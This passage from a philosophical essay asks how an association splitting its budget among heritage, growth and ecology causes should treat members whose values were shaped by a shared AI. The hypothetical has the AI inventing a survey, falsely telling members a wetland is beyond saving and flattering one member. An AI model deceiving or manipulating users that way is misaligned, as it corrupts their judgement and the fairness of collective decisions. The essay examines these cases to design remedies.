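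The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between global and local autonomy. An addicted smoker is an autonomous person, although she may be unable to control her smoking. Likewise, a member who believed an invented survey has a local problem, which affects her view of wetlands but not of the budget or the treasurer. Christman sets a low bar for taking part in public deliberation. People may be torn, or change their minds as they hear new arguments. They fall short if contradictory desires drive them in ways they do not admit, so that they say one thing and then do the opposite. None of the twelve is in that condition, so none should lose her standing.

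The effect on the division is another reason to set aside only the badly formed value and keep the member's full weight. If the association left out the six members who would repudiate their change, it would count 94 people and allot 40.4 units to heritage, 31.9 to growth and 27.7 to ecology. Growth would gain nearly two units because the AI deceived or disappointed other people. Halving the six members' weight has a similar effect, giving 39.2, 30.9 and 29.9. If the association instead counts the six for heritage, everyone keeps a full hundredth of the total weight and growth stays at 30.

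The opposite danger is assuming that everyone's endorsement is free. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Charles Mills argues that theories of legitimacy which take citizens' capacity for reflection for granted leave out the domination that has damaged it. An association that never questioned a vote could overlook the harm its own AI had done to the members who depended on it most. It can acknowledge that harm without concluding that those members are unfit to vote.

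### The members nobody screened

The fifty original heritage supporters never had to show where their views came from. Some may have learned to love churches at a school that allowed no questions, and others may have joined to please a parent. If the association examines only the members who changed their minds, it holds new values to a standard it never applied to the old ones.

A heritage supporter can reply that the members accepted one another as they were when they made the agreement, and that this acceptance gives the original values their authority. This is a fair reply about the starting weights, and no agreement would be possible if the members had to re-examine how everyone's upbringing formed their values. The AI's influence also differs from that of upbringing, because one AI talks to all the members at once, while their hundred upbringings influenced them in many directions and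 nobody arranged those upbringings to win this vote.

But the reply does not justify examining only the people who moved. If the association looks into the AI's influence, it should also look at the members who stayed, because an AI can keep people where they are. Suppose the AI falsely told some members that the wetland was already beyond saving. Suppose also that four of the remaining 38 heritage supporters would have moved to ecology if they had known the truth. Christman's test, applied to everybody, then gives 40 units to heritage, 30 to growth and 30 to ecology. A recount cannot reveal these four, since they appear in both columns as heritage supporters.

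To be fair, the test must also be able to support a change. A member who learns how her school taught her to revere old buildings, and then rejects that value, has as good a claim to change her position as anyone.

### Insult, accusation and delay

It is insulting to tell a member that her sincere conviction does not count, and worse to add that a machine has tampered with her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone under severe outside pressure may still have the basic ability to consider her options and choose. Overriding her for her own good then shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, though there may sometimes be sufficient reason to do it. The association's case is a little different because it would be acting to protect the other members' shares, not for her good. Her mistake takes a unit away from heritage, which gives the others a legitimate interest,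 but the message is still insulting to her.

Contract law leaves a similar decision to the person who was misled. A contract that someone signs because of fraud is usually *voidable*, which means that she may cancel it or keep it, and no court has to call her incompetent. If the association followed this model, it would tell the three misled members what had happened and let them decide whether to change their votes. This would avoid insulting them but would offer less protection, because the deceived person in a contract is normally the one harmed, whereas a misled member may be content while the heritage supporters are harmed.

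People can also use a rule against badly formed values to attack their opponents. Once heritage supporters can block a move to ecology by alleging influence, ecology supporters will do the same to anyone who moves the other way, and soon everyone who changes sides will be under suspicion. Neither side will judge these cases reliably. Christman reviews psychological evidence that people systematically misjudge how far character or circumstances explain behaviour, including their own, and that they look for flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. Each side can easily believe that its own recruits listened to reason and the other side's were tricked.

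The association can make accusations less useful as a weapon. Quante's default-and-challenge structure already requires a specific reason for doubt, and here the reason should be a particular act, such as a false statement in a transcript. Whoever examines the complaint could read a version with the names of the causes replaced by letters such as A and B, so that she does not know which side her decision will favour. Accusations would still take up the accused member's time and embarrass them.

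The obvious candidates to do the examining are all unsuitable. The AI would be judging its own conduct, the members have money at stake, and an outsider would have to decide what a person would think after long reflection that may never take place. Suppose an outsider gets each case right 80% of the time. If she examines only the twelve who moved, she will on average set aside 4.8 of the six badly formed values and 1.2 of the six sound ones. The total is six, so the average division is 44, 30 and 26, which is correct, but she will still have misjudged two or three people. If she examines all hundred members, and the same six values are the only bad ones, she will wrongly set aside about 19 sound values. Fairness is a reason to examine everyone, but examining only those about whom there is specific evidence would produce fewer errors.

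If the association simply freezes the old division while she works, heritage receives 50 units each year instead of the 44 that Christman's test would give it. A two-year inquiry therefore gives heritage twelve extra units whatever the outcome, so heritage's supporters have a reason to make complaints and prolong the inquiries. The argument from authenticity doesn't support the freeze. It implies that a badly formed value gives no ground for reweighting, but accurate argument persuaded five of the members, and their change of values is a good ground for moving five units.

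### A rule against gaining from one's own influence

A narrower rule avoids several of these problems. If a party, the AI or its operator exerts influence by means the agreement forbids, it may not gain from that influence through a revision of the agreement. Courts have long applied a similar principle. In Riggs v. Palmer (1889), New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will in his favour was formally valid. The court did not need to question the grandfather's state of mind when he signed the will, because Palmer's crime was reason enough.

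The words "by means the agreement forbids" are necessary. Without them, ecology supporters could never gain from making a good case for ecology, and members would have a reason to stop talking to one another. The members would have to list the forbidden means in advance, and the list could start with false claims, undisclosed instructions to the AI, and withdrawing a service to change demand.

Suppose some ecology campaigners had secretly told the AI to invent the survey. Under the rule, the three units that the survey brought them go back, and the division is 41, 30 and 29. Nobody has to decide whether the three misled members' concern for wetlands is authentic, because the finding is about what the campaigners did, and the evidence for that is in the AI's instructions and records. It also doesn't matter that nobody screened the original values, because the rule applies only to conduct after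 the agreement. The rule applies equally to a party that uses the AI to stop its own supporters from leaving.

The case is harder if the AI invented the survey without instructions from anyone. The ecology supporters did nothing wrong, so the narrow rule lets them keep three units they gained through a falsehood. Boris's two extra hours of computing time, which he got through a fault he didn't cause, raise the same difficulty. Extending the rule so that no cause gains from forbidden influence, whoever exerted it, would invite sabotage. A heritage supporter who expected five members to move to ecology for good reasons could send them a false leaflet in favour of ecology, arrange for someone to discover it, and demand that the association cancel their move. Under the narrow rule this trick would fail, because ecology supporters did not send the leaflet. It therefore seems better to keep the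 rule narrow and treat an AI's unprompted falsehoods as a fault in shared equipment, which the association should correct before it counts again.

An AI cannot receive money, but its operator or its training can benefit from what it does to people. The operator who withdrew the planning function saves money as long as members do not ask for it back, and three of them have stopped wanting it. Under the rule, the operator may not cite their contentment as a reason to leave the function off. Similarly, developers who score an AI by its users' satisfaction should not give it credit for satisfaction that comes from users wanting less. Applying the rule in these cases takes nothing from the ecology supporters, who had no part in the matter.

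Returning the gain may not be enough to deter anyone. If the campaigners expect to gain three units and there is only a one in four chance that somebody will catch them, they lose nothing by trying. With a gain of $g$ and a chance $d$ of discovery, an additional penalty $k$ makes the attempt a bad bet only if

$$d\,k > (1-d)\,g, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > \frac{(1-d)\,g}{d}.$$

Here $k$ would have to exceed nine units. Taking that much from ecology would punish all its supporters, most of whom knew nothing about the survey. It would be fairer to act against the people responsible, for example by withdrawing their access to the AI's settings. Better records would also help, since a higher chance of discovery reduces the penalty needed.

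Under the rule, a badly formed value still counts if no party to the agreement influenced it, as when an accident or a cult outside the association changes a member's mind. That is probably right for an association. The other members can fairly demand that nobody uses the shared AI against them, but it is harder to see why they are entitled to protection from everything else that changes people's minds.

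### Suspending, discounting, deliberating again and restoring

The association can respond to the seven doubtful members in several ways, which suit different problems. The least intrusive is to *suspend* the disputed part of the recount. The association pays out 38 units to heritage, 30 to growth and 25 to ecology, and keeps the remaining 7 in reserve. This is much better than freezing the whole division, because the five undisputed units move at once and no cause profits from delay. However, the reserved money goes unused in the meantime. If the marsh needs a new sluice before winter, leaving seven units idle may do more harm than putting a few in the wrong place. Waiting is easier to justify for an irreversible decision, such as selling a building.

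A second option is to *discount by degree*. If there is a chance $p$ that a member would keep her new value after undistorted reflection, the association can assign $p$ of her unit to ecology and the remaining $1-p$ to heritage. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.1 for each misled member, 0.5 for each member who adapted and 0.9 for the flattered one. The division is then 42.3, 30 and 27.7. Each member still has one full unit, so the method discounts her new value without reducing her weight. It also avoids an all-or-nothing verdict where the evidence is mixed. But nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities it requires, and a member may be more offended to learn that hers is 10% than to hear a plain objection. Deception would also still have some effect, because a tenth of each misled member's unit would go to ecology.

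*Deliberating again* means telling the members what happened, giving them a good case for each side and some time without the AI, and then asking them to vote. Christman's view of public commitment supports this remedy, and no one has to guess what a member would think. In the invented example it leads to 44, 30 and 26. Real results may be less tidy, because a correction can push people past their starting point, as the debriefing did in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues.

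Reflection can also mislead in the other direction. Christman mentions Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue. When he thinks about it, he remembers that she is his cousin and that he is still married, and decides he feels only a friend's concern. His reflection expresses his upbringing, and his jealousy is the better guide to what he feels. A member who renounces ecology after her oldest friends in the heritage group explain how the AI misled her may be making the same mistake. It would be wise to let her vote in private and ask her again some months later.

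Public discussion may improve the values that members bring to the vote. Goodin observes that people often judge collective decisions by different standards from private ones. At mid-century death rates, a purely selfish forty-year-old American should have valued a benefit about 0.4% less for each year he had to wait, and an Indian of the same age about 2.15% less. Yet people vote for projects that will pay off only after they are dead. Goodin argues that a single vote rarely changes the outcome of an election, so voters have no selfish reason to choose either side and are free to vote on principle. In the association, a single vote always moves exactly one unit. Members who stand to benefit from a cause may therefore vote more selfishly than citizens do, and discussion will not remove that incentive.

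While the planning function is still missing, deliberation cannot do much for the three members who adapted, because explaining the cause of their frustration will not make chapel repairs any easier to plan. The association has to restore the function the operator took away and leave it in place long enough for them to use it. After that, it should accept whichever cause they choose. Restoration can also mean repaying lost money. If the association had acted on the invented survey for two years before discovering the fabrication, heritage would have lost six units. The association could repay them from a common fund, so that innocent ecology supporters do not have to give up money they have already spent.

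These remedies work best in sequence. The association can move the five undisputed units at once and hold seven in reserve. It can then have the operator correct the survey and restore the planning function before asking the seven members again. If the flattered member repeats that she supports ecology, her unit goes there, and nobody needs to rule on her months of conversation. The members should agree on a deadline, perhaps a year, before any dispute arises. If the inquiry has not finished by then, the reserved units should follow each member's latest vote, so that no party gains by prolonging the inquiry to keep its old share.
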